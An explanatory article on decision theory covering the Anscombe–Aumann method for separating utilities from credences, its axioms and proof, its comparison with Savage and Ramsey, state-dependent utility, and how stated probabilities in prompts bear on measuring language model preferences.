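# Anscombe–Aumann lotteries and probabilities stated in prompts to language models

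## Why do choices alone not show what an agent wants?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or, arguably, a computer program. Measuring desires is a long-standing problem in the field because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers infer them from choices, but a choice under uncertainty depends both on how much the agent wants the possible results and on how likely it thinks they are. In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed a way to separate desires from beliefs, starting from gambles with known odds, such as bets on a roulette wheel. Researchers who measure the preferences of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do something similar when they write probabilities into the text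 they give a model.

### One bet, several explanations

Suppose an agent trades a cinema ticket for a bet that gives it a weekend in Rome if a certain horse wins this afternoon, and nothing if the horse loses. This choice alone does not show how much the agent wants to go to Rome.

Two terms help here. A *credence* is an agent's own degree of belief in something, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Put the utility of getting nothing at 0 and the utility of the cinema ticket at 1. If the agent values the bet at its credence in the horse times its utility for Rome, it will accept whenever that product is greater than 1. Many different agents fit the description:

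| | Credence that the horse wins | Utility of Rome | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire, long shot | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| Moderate desire, fair chance | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Weak desire, likely winner | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 |

An observer can't tell the three agents apart by changing what she asks them to give up. All three would still accept if she asked for something worth 1.9 instead of the cinema ticket, and all three would refuse if she asked for something worth 2.1. She could measure the product to any precision this way and still not know its factors.

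The exchange does show that Rome is worth more to the agent than the cinema ticket, since a credence cannot exceed 1, and that the agent gives the horse at least some chance. But within those limits, halving the credence exactly offsets doubling the utility. The philosopher Donald Davidson described preference in general as the product of two considerations: the value we set on the possible consequences, and how strongly we believe they will follow.

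The same thing happens with ordinary bets, where the agent can also lose money. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes for economics students, compares two ten-dollar bets on a three-horse race, one at even money on Archibald and one at two to one on Cumberbach. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor, she prefers the first bet when she thinks Archibald is more than one and a half times as likely to win as Cumberbach. But suppose she needs ten dollars for the fare home and has no use for more. Winning twenty is then worth no more to her than winning ten, so she prefers the first bet if she thinks Archibald is even slightly more likely to win than Cumberbach. An observer therefore has to assume something about her desires to infer her belief from her choice.

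Researchers who infer goals from behaviour already know about this problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites earlier work on it from decision theory and from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. The problem also arises in statistical practice. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) found that his model's belief and utility parameters traded off against each other when he fitted them only to choices under uncertainty.

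Some sets of choices reveal more about an agent than a single bet does. If an agent can bet on either heads or tails for the same prize, its preference shows which side it thinks is more likely, however much it values the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives this example and adds that the prize must be worth the same whichever way the coin lands. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 built general theories that derive both beliefs and desires from preferences, but these theories require a very large number of comparisons and further assumptions of that kind. So the claim that choices alone do not show what an agent wants applies when no such assumptions are made.

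### Why this troubles theories of desire

If a desire is just a disposition to act, an observer's ignorance of what an agent wants is more than a practical problem, because only actions can then distinguish one desire from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this action-based theory is the most widely held account of what desires are.

On the simplest account, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This makes it too easy to have a desire. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, so the account implies that she wants to. The usual repair is to define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. This definition no longer implies that the woman wants to stutter, but it defines desire in terms of belief.

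Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices requires assumptions about its desires, just as inferring its desires requires assumptions about its beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that show this dependence. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. Philosophers use the term *belief–desire holism* for the underlying idea that behaviour is evidence about beliefs and desires together, not about either separately. In McGinn's example from *Belief, Desire, and Action*, someone who wants to stay dry will not take an umbrella unless she believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and someone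 who believes this may still leave her umbrella at home because she feels like getting soaked.

One objection is that this definition of desire is circular. Roderick Chisholm and Hilary Putnam pressed this objection against behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* reports that most philosophers consider it the most damaging objection to behaviourism. The paper also sets out the standard reply, which David Lewis devised in 1972 for a rival theory called functionalism. Lewis defined all the states together. For belief and desire, a definition of this kind is roughly this: one internal state tends to arise from evidence, another sets goals, and together they cause action. Belief is whatever plays the first role, and desire is whatever plays the second. The descriptions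 of these roles contain no mental words, so the definition is not circular.

That reply may well save the definition, but it does little to help the observer of the bet on Rome, because each row of the table describes a pair of states that would together cause the same choice. Interpretationists face a similar problem. As Lederman and Mahowald put it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. All three rows explain the exchange equally well, so an interpretationist needs more behaviour to choose between them. If the rows explained all possible behaviour equally well, she would have to conclude that there was no fact about which one was correct.

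Evidence about what an agent wants could also come from inside the agent. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers points out that Davidson limited his ideal interpreter to evidence from behaviour, while Lewis also allowed the physical facts. Chalmers himself is interested in working out an AI system's beliefs and desires from the computational facts about it. Most work on the preferences of language models still relies on what the models choose.

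### Measuring desire with known chances

The observer could break the tie more simply if she knew the agent's credence, because she could then calculate the utility by division. If the agent values a bet at 2 and has a credence of 0.1 that it will win Rome, then Rome is worth 20 to the agent. The observer therefore needs a bet for which she can safely assume that the agent assigns the same odds as she does.

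In Dean's example, a ten-dollar bet on number 7 at a roulette wheel with 38 slots pays out 350 dollars with probability 1/38. This probability is an *objective chance*, meaning that the physical set-up fixes it regardless of what anyone thinks. A race with three horses has no such known probability. The number of horses doesn't imply that each has a one in three chance of winning because, as Dean points out, one of them may have only three legs. Economists call the roulette case "risk" and the race "uncertainty".

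A *lottery*, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a given probability for each. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here the O's are the outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the agent's utility function. An agent who always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility is an expected utility maximiser.

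Lotteries make it possible to measure how strong a preference is as well as which way it points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory works through a choice of holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, which leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So consider a lottery that sends you to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam, and adjust the probability until you have no preference between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. Suppose this happens at 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be

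¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

This procedure is called the *standard gamble*. A very low figure, say 1/20, would have meant that Bangkok was barely better than Amsterdam, because even such a small chance of Cardiff was enough to match it.

An agent's ranking of the three cities would not have been enough to determine that number. If utilities record only an order, any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well, so averages of them are meaningless. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has utilities 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

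But why suppose that an agent values lotteries by their expected utility in the first place? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this with a theorem in the 1940s. It starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
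- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does so after someone mixes the same third option, in the same proportion, into both.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Such an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, even if it calculates nothing and has never heard of utility. The standard gamble measures its utilities.

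Those numbers are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit (mathematicians say "up to positive linear transformation"), just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. In the holiday example, we could multiply each utility by four and add one, which gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so comparisons between gaps reflect the agent's preferences. The claim that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam does not, because it holds on the new scale but is meaningless on the original one, where Amsterdam is at 0. The numbers of two different people can't be compared either. Both may put Bangkok at 3/4, even if the three cities range from terrible to wonderful for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

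The theorem is also limited because its probabilities are part of the description of the lotteries. According to the University of Pittsburgh's lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), every decision maker must perceive the same probabilities, so people can differ only in their utilities. The theorem therefore recovers desires on the assumption that the observer already has the relevant beliefs right. Anscombe and Aumann added a second step, which uses the utilities from the roulette wheel to measure credences about the horse race.

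### Asking a language model

A large language model takes a text, called the *prompt*, and continues it one word or part of a word at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

Researchers mostly find out what a language model prefers by asking it. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and showed pairs of them to 23 models. Each prompt posed a *forced choice* by presenting two options, asking "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and instructing the model to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick whichever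 came first, then counted how often it picked each outcome.

From the counts they estimated utilities. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Outcomes with equal means split the choices evenly, and a gap as large as the square root in the denominator gives about 84% to the better one. The answers turned out to be fairly orderly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

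People disagree about whether patterns in a language model's choices amount to real desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find good evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. They leave open whether the models also have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires. For measurement, "preference" can mean just a stable pattern in which options a model picks.

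The problem with the bet on Rome also arises here, even in the thin sense. Suppose AI property rights come out with a utility of −4, on a scale where no change is 0. The model might have a credence of 0.4 that they would lead to a harm with a utility of −10, or a credence of 0.8 that they would lead to a harm with a utility of −5. It would make the same choices in either case. Swapping the order of the options corrects for position bias, and repeating the question averages out noise, but neither separates what the model values from what it expects to happen. Mazeika and colleagues note that expected utility combines an agent's evaluations with its model of the world.

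The natural remedy is to state the odds in the question, as in the holiday example. A researcher can offer the model a choice between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another, then solve for the utilities as before. The 70% is a *stated probability*, a number that the experimenter tells the agent, but the calculation works only if it is also the agent's credence. A gambler at a roulette table can count the slots and watch the wheel spin, whereas a language model has only a sentence about an event that will probably never happen, so its credence may differ from the number in the prompt.

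## How does the Anscombe–Aumann method find utility first and probability second?

Anscombe and Aumann begin *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) by distinguishing two main senses of the word "probability". One belongs to logic and means roughly plausibility. The other belongs to physics, and anyone can estimate it by running trials and counting the successes. The chances on a roulette wheel are physical, whereas a bettor's credence that a horse will win is a matter of plausibility. Anscombe and Aumann set out to define credences in terms of physical chances. Their definition is constructive, meaning that an observer can calculate a person's credences from that person's observed preferences. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe the physical probabilities as a yardstick for the subjective ones.

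### Two measurements and a prediction

Suppose an agent prefers a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Paris, and a weekend in Paris to staying at home. A horse is racing this afternoon. The observer wants to know the agent's utilities for the three prizes and its credence that the horse will win.

She starts with the roulette wheel and ignores the horse. She puts the utility of Rome at 1 and the utility of staying at home at 0, then runs a standard gamble. If the agent is indifferent between Paris for certain and a 0.7 chance of Rome (otherwise home), then

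u(Paris) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Next she offers the agent a ticket whose prize is Rome if the horse wins and staying at home if it loses. She also offers a spin of the wheel for the same two prizes, and adjusts the spin's chance of Rome until the agent is indifferent between the two. That chance is the ticket's *matching chance*. Suppose it is 0.35. If P is the agent's credence that the horse will win, the ticket is worth P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P. The spin is worth 0.35, so P = 0.35.

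The strength of the agent's desire for Rome makes no difference to the second measurement. Whatever the utilities are, indifference means that

P·u(Rome) + (1 − P)·u(home) = 0.35·u(Rome) + 0.65·u(home)

and as long as Rome is better than home, the only solution is P = 0.35. When the agent gave up a cinema ticket for a bet on Rome, a strong desire could make up for a low credence. Here it gives up one chance of Rome for another, so the desire cancels out.

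An observer who wanted only the credence could therefore skip Paris altogether. Bastianello and Vergopoulos prove a version of the result with just two prizes, which they recommend to experimenters who want to measure beliefs alone. The utilities become necessary once the prizes differ. They also provide another way to find a credence, which Ramsey had proposed in the 1920s. If the agent likes the Rome ticket exactly as much as some middling prize d for certain, then

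P = (u(d) − u(home)) / (u(Rome) − u(home))

With both numbers in hand, the observer can predict choices that the agent has not yet made. Take a ticket that pays Paris if the horse wins and otherwise leaves the agent at home. Its value should be

0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.245

So the agent should be indifferent between this ticket and a 0.245 chance of Rome. To test this, the observer can offer to swap the Paris ticket for a 0.2 chance of Rome, where the agent should keep the ticket, and then for a 0.3 chance, where it should switch to the wheel. Suppose the agent is indifferent at 0.3 instead. A credence of 0.35 would then require a utility of about 0.86 for Paris, and a utility of 0.7 would require a credence of about 0.43. Neither fits the earlier answers, so the agent violates at least one of the method's assumptions, but this result alone doesn't show which.

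Another test uses a ticket that pays Rome if the horse *loses*, which should have a matching chance of 0.65. With several horses, the observer can measure the matching chances for a bet on one horse, a bet on another, and a bet that either of them wins. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, point out that the third number must equal the sum of the first two. They add that Daniel Ellsberg devised examples in 1961 in which this fails.

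### Roulette lotteries and horse lotteries

The 1963 paper shows which assumptions about an agent's preferences are enough to justify these calculations. A *roulette lottery* is an ordinary lottery with objective chances. A *horse lottery* assigns a roulette lottery to each horse, and the agent receives the one that goes with the winner. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares this to a bet at the races that pays out in vouchers for a roulette table instead of cash. If there are s horses, we can write a horse lottery as

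[R₁, R₂, …, Rₛ]

where R₁ is the roulette lottery that the agent gets if horse 1 wins, and so on. A definite prize counts as a roulette lottery that gives the prize with probability 1. If we treat the race as having two results, "wins" and "loses", the first ticket above is [Rome, home] and the second is [Paris, home]. Most later writers call a horse lottery an *act*.

In the original version, the agent has two preference orders. One ranks roulette lotteries over ordinary prizes. The other ranks roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries, such as a spin that gives the agent [Rome, home] on red and [home, Rome] on black. Fishburn explains in *Subjective Expected Utility* that a gamble of this second kind can have three stages. A first spin selects a horse lottery, the race selects a roulette lottery, and a second spin selects the prize.

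Anscombe and Aumann assumed that each order meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. There are then two utility functions: u for roulette lotteries over prizes, and u* for roulette lotteries over horse lotteries. Both have the *expected utility property*: the value of a lottery is its expected utility. Mathematicians describe such a function as linear in the chances. If a spin gives horse lottery h with probability λ and horse lottery g otherwise, then

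u*(spin) = λ·u*(h) + (1 − λ)·u*(g)

The paper also assumes a best prize and a worst prize, here Rome and home. We can set u to 1 for Rome and 0 for home, and u* to 1 for getting Rome whichever horse wins and 0 for staying home whichever horse wins.

The conditions so far apply to each order separately, so an agent could satisfy them all and still rank Rome above home but the horse lottery [home, home] above [Rome, Rome]. In his account of the paper, Fishburn directly rules out such a reversal for the best and worst prizes. Anscombe and Aumann then added two assumptions that link the orders more generally.

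The first is *monotonicity in the prizes*. Two horse lotteries may differ only in what they pay if one particular horse wins. In that case, if the agent likes the first lottery's payment for that horse at least as much as the second's, it likes the first lottery at least as much as the second.

The second, *reversal of order*, is that the agent does not mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Suppose a spin before the race gives h with probability λ and g otherwise. The agent could instead hold a single horse lottery in which the wheel spins after the race and, if horse i wins, gives hᵢ with probability λ and gᵢ otherwise. Whichever horse wins, both arrangements give the agent the same chance of each prize, and the agent must be indifferent between them.

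These assumptions explain why the observer could multiply 0.35 by 0.7 to value the Paris ticket:

1. The agent is indifferent between Paris and a 0.7 chance of Rome. By monotonicity, it values the Paris ticket as much as a ticket that pays a 0.7 chance of Rome if the horse wins and otherwise leaves it at home.
2. By reversal of order, the wheel can spin first. The agent then has a 0.7 chance of getting the Rome ticket, and otherwise stays at home whatever the horse does.
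3. The Rome ticket is as good as a 0.35 chance of Rome. So the agent has something as good as a 0.7 chance of a 0.35 chance of Rome, which comes to 0.245.

The third step relies on the expected utility property because it replaces the Rome ticket inside a larger lottery with something equally good and then multiplies the chances.

### The theorem and its proof

If an agent's preferences meet all of these conditions, there are unique weights p₁, …, pₛ, none of them negative and adding up to one, such that for every horse lottery

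u*[R₁, …, Rₛ] = p₁·u(R₁) + … + pₛ·u(Rₛ)

The weights behave like probabilities, and Anscombe and Aumann defined the agent's subjective probabilities as these weights. The weight for horse i is the utility of a bet that pays the best prize if horse i wins and the worst prize otherwise, so it is also the matching chance for that bet.

The weights must add up to one, though this isn't obvious in advance. Suppose a spin gives an agent either a bet on our horse, [Rome, home], or a bet against it, [home, Rome], with a half chance of each. By the expected utility property, the spin is worth half the sum of the two bets' values. By reversal of order, the spin is as good as a half chance of Rome whichever way the race goes, which is worth exactly 0.5. So the two bets must be worth 1 in total. If one is worth 0.35, the other must be worth 0.65, even though the descriptions of the bets alone don't rule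 out 0.55.

The full proof extends this trick. With two horses it goes as follows:

1. Apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to each preference order. This gives the utility functions u and u*, both linear in the chances.

2. By monotonicity, replacing R₁ with an equally good roulette lottery leaves the value of the horse lottery unchanged, and the same goes for R₂. So only the utilities matter. Let r₁ = u(R₁) and r₂ = u(R₂), and write W(r₁, r₂) for the value of the horse lottery. The scale already fixes W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

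3. Compare two spins of the wheel. One gives (r₁, 0) or (0, r₂), with a half chance of each. The other gives (r₁, r₂) or (0, 0), also with a half chance of each. By reversal of order, both are as good as the horse lottery (r₁/2, r₂/2), so they have the same value:

   ½W(r₁, 0) + ½W(0, r₂) = ½W(r₁, r₂) + ½W(0, 0)

   Since W(0, 0) = 0, it follows that W(r₁, r₂) = W(r₁, 0) + W(0, r₂).

4. The horse lottery (r₁, 0) is as good as a spin that gives (1, 0) with probability r₁ and (0, 0) otherwise. So W(r₁, 0) = r₁·W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, r₂) = r₂·W(0, 1).

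5. Let p₁ = W(1, 0) and p₂ = W(0, 1). Then W(r₁, r₂) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂. Monotonicity means that neither weight is negative, and putting r₁ = r₂ = 1 shows that they add up to one. No other weights would work, because the formula itself gives a bet on horse 1 the value p₁.

Steps 3 and 4 rely mainly on linearity in the chances. In step 3, it splits the value of a horse lottery into a separate part for each horse. In step 4, it makes each part proportional to the utility of what the agent receives if that horse wins. Both steps assume that the agent weights each result on the wheel by its given chance. If the agent gave a one-half chance a weight other than one half, the equation in step 3 would not follow. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2001) defines mixtures of acts without any given chances, partly because people may distort the probabilities of a randomising device.

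The argument is the same with more horses. For n horses, HET Website's version uses n acts, each differing from a fixed act only in what it pays if one particular horse wins, and gives each act a chance of 1/n. The original theorem covers races with a finite number of possible results, and Fishburn reports that Ferreira extended it to infinitely many in 1972.

The weights do not depend on which prizes the bets use. *Subjective Probability*, a mathematical appendix on the 1963 approach, defines each weight with any two roulette lotteries, one better than the other, and notes that every such pair gives the same result. If the agent's credence in the horse is 0.35, a bet on it for Paris against staying at home must match a 0.35 chance of Paris, just as a bet for Rome matches a 0.35 chance of Rome. An observer can check this by measuring the credence once with each prize.

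### The modern form

Most writers now use a simpler version, which Bastianello and Vergopoulos credit mainly to a 1970 book by Fishburn. It starts from a set S of *states*, each a way the uncertain matter could turn out, such as a particular horse winning. An act f is a function that assigns a lottery f(s) to each state s. A lottery counts as a constant act, which assigns the same lottery to every state. Lotteries and acts can therefore be compared within one preference order, so the second order is no longer needed.

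The agent's acts can be mixed state by state. For any two acts f and g and any number α from 0 to 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g is the act that pays

(αf + (1 − α)g)(s) = αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s)

in each state s. For example, let f be the Rome ticket and let g be Paris whatever happens. If we mix them half and half, the new act pays a half chance of Rome and a half chance of Paris if the horse wins, and a half chance of Paris and a half chance of staying at home if it loses. These two lotteries have utilities of 0.85 and 0.35. With a credence of 0.35 in the horse, the mixture is worth 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.525. This is halfway between the value of the Rome ticket (0.35) and the value of Paris (0.7).

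Under this definition the wheel always spins after the race, so reversal of order is no longer a separate axiom. According to *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024), fixing the timing this way does not restrict agents who maximise subjective expected utility, but it excludes some plausible choices by people who dislike unknown odds.

The modern version has five axioms. In the table, f ≿ g means the agent likes f at least as much as g, and f ≻ g means it strictly prefers f to g.

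| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Order | ≿ is complete and transitive | The agent can compare any two acts. If it likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, it likes f at least as much as h. |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h | A small enough chance of h does not spoil f, and a small enough chance of f does not rescue h. |
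| Independence | For every h and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1: f ≿ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≿ αg + (1 − α)h | Mixing the same third act into both, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) for every s, then f ≿ g | If the agent likes what f pays at least as much as what g pays in every state, it likes f at least as much as g. |
| Non-triviality | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent between everything. |

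An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a probability P(s) for each state and a utility function u, not the same for all outcomes, such that

f ≿ g if and only if Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)·u(g(s))

Here each sum runs over the states, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f assigns to state s. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

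The axioms of order, continuity and independence do a good deal by themselves. As the University of Pittsburgh notes, *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility*, explain, they imply that the agent values an act by adding up one number for each state. But each state may have its own utility function, and these functions don't determine any unique probabilities. In our example, the agent's numbers at this stage look like this:

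| What the act pays | Contribution if the horse wins | Contribution if the horse loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Paris | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Home | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is a product of credence and utility, like the value of the bet on Rome, which three quite different agents could share. Monotonicity lets us separate the two. It requires an agent that gives both results some chance to rank lotteries the same way whether they follow a win or a loss by the horse. Utilities that rank lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit, so one column has to be a scaled copy of the other. Paris is 70% of the way from home to Rome in both columns. Each column's share of the total is the agent's credence in that result, 0.35 for a win and 0.65 for a loss. If Paris had contributed 0.3 instead of 0.455 in the second column, no single utility for Paris would have fitted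 both columns.

Calling these shares credences also takes for granted that Rome is worth the same to the agent whether the horse wins or loses.

Non-triviality rules out an agent that is indifferent between all acts, since any probabilities would describe it equally well. The axioms do allow the agent to ignore some states. If what an act yields in a certain state never matters to the agent, economists call the state *null*, and the theorem gives it a probability of 0.

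### Why this is simpler than Savage's theory

In Savage's 1954 theory, each act assigns a definite outcome to each state, without a roulette wheel or any other given chances. Savage derived probability first and utility second, the opposite of Anscombe and Aumann's order.

He began by ranking events by their probability, using bets for the same prize, like the choice between heads and tails. This works without any numbers, but a ranking alone may not be enough to determine the numbers. Suppose one bettor gives three horses credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Both would rank every possible bet on one or two of the horses in the same order, as long as the prize stays the same:

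- horse 1 or 2
- horse 1 or 3
- horse 1
- horse 2 or 3
- horse 2
- horse 3

With a roulette wheel, the observer could tell the bettors apart in one measurement, because the first bettor would value a bet on horse 1 the same as a 0.6 chance on the wheel, and the second would value it the same as a 0.7 chance.

Savage solved the problem by assuming a much larger supply of events. Whenever the agent prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into a finite number of events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse the preference. With his other axioms, this implies that any event has a part with exactly half its probability, a part with exactly a third, and so on for every fraction. Comparing each horse's winning with these events then determines its probability. But as Fishburn notes, this requires uncountably many states,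 and a race between three horses has only three.

Once Savage had the probabilities, he could treat acts as lotteries. He showed that his axioms imply the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for those lotteries, then used the theorem to get the utilities. Anscombe and Aumann started with the theorem and needed only a little algebra to find the probabilities. Others, including Herman Rubin in 1949, had used given chances for similar purposes, but Sarin and Wakker report that Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 version proved the most attractive because its axioms are easy to understand and its proofs are simple.

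Ramsey's earlier proposal falls between the two. He looked for an event with a credence of one half. He could identify one by checking that the agent did not care which of two prizes was paid if the event happened and which was paid if it didn't. He used bets on that event to measure utilities, then used the utilities to measure other credences. So Ramsey also found utility first, but he had only the equivalent of one fair coin, while Anscombe and Aumann had a wheel that could give any chance. To get precise numbers, he needed an infinite range of outcomes, with utilities arbitrarily close together. Fishburn concludes more generally that theories that allow a small number of states and still give unique numbers have to make strong assumptions elsewhere.

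Anscombe and Aumann's own strong assumption is that the agent can rank a very large set of acts. Sarin and Wakker illustrate it with a bettor at a three-horse race who is considering a dollar on horse 1, a dollar on horse 2, or no bet. The possible net results are winning nine dollars, winning one dollar, breaking even and losing one dollar. The 1963 theory requires the bettor to have preferences over every way of assigning these four results to the three horses, including a ticket that wins nine dollars whichever horse comes first. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such assignments (Sarin and Wakker say 81, apparently because they calculated 3⁴ instead of 4³). The bettor must also have preferences over every way of assigning *lotteries* over the four results to the horses, and there are infinitely many of these. The original version also requires preferences over lotteries that have these assignments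 as prizes.

An observer who only wants to measure the bettor's utilities and credences needs far fewer comparisons. Sarin and Wakker show that it is enough to have roulette lotteries over the four results, the bets under consideration, and six simple bets with the same two prizes, one on each horse and one against each. Their acts never pay out in roulette vouchers, so the question of whether the wheel spins before or after the race does not arise. In its place they make three assumptions that follow the steps of the measurement:

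- The agent values roulette lotteries by their expected utility.
- The matching chances of separate events add up.
- The agent is indifferent between an act and the roulette lottery that pays the same prizes with the matching chances.

They combine these assumptions with some routine conditions, such as transitivity, to derive the same formula as Anscombe and Aumann. In the example of Rome and Paris, the third assumption makes the Paris ticket as good as a 0.35 chance of Paris, and the first makes that chance as good as a 0.245 chance of Rome.

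Some theorists object to the whole family of methods because it assumes the wheel's probabilities instead of deriving them from the agent's preferences. David Krantz and colleagues raised this objection in 1971. Savage had already mentioned one way to meet such an objection, which is to include the wheel's positions in the description of the states. The agent's probabilities for the wheel then follow from its preferences like any others, but this brings back Savage's more complicated axioms.

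John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer took a middle course in 1964. Their randomising device picks a point in a square, and they use one coordinate to measure utilities and the other to measure credences. One of their axioms requires the agent to be indifferent between winning a prize if the point lands in one region and winning the same prize if it lands in any other region of equal area, so they do not just declare that every point is equally likely. For a roulette wheel, the corresponding test would be to let the agent choose which slot to bet on and see whether it would pay anything to switch.

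## Which assumptions does the method rest on?

### A prize is worth the same in every state

The matching chance of the Rome ticket equals the agent's credence in the horse only if Rome is worth as much to the agent when the horse wins as when it loses. Economists call this assumption *state-independent utility*. Only the first agent in this table satisfies it. Staying at home is worth 0 to both agents.

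| | Credence in a win | Credence in a loss | Utility of Rome after a win | Utility of Rome after a loss | Credence × utility, win | Credence × utility, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both of the second agent's products are two thirds of the first agent's, and shrinking every product by the same factor doesn't change which option is best. If the second agent's other prizes also lose half their value when the horse wins, the two agents will make the same choices between all horse lotteries, and both will have a matching chance of 1/2.

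Many other pairs of credences would fit the same choices. To find them, we can multiply the credence in each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the credences to add up to one. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem picks out a unique set of probabilities only among descriptions that use the same utilities in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this restriction a tacit convention and points out that the axioms do not imply it.

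Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can assign one agent two different credences. In a simplified version of their exchange-rate example, a dollar will buy 100 yen if a certain party wins an election and 200 yen if it loses. The agent values small sums in proportion to their size, and is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the party wins and receiving a dollar if it loses. An observer who offers only dollars finds that all the axioms hold, and calculates a credence of 1/2 that the party will win. An observer who offers only yen also finds that all the axioms hold, but calculates a credence of 2/3. The agent values a yen bet on a win twice as much as the same bet on a loss, because 200 yen will be worth two dollars if the party wins and one dollar if it loses. Each observer has assumed that her own currency is worth the same in both states.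 If they offered both currencies together, they would find a violation of monotonicity, but they still could not tell which currency, if either, kept its value.

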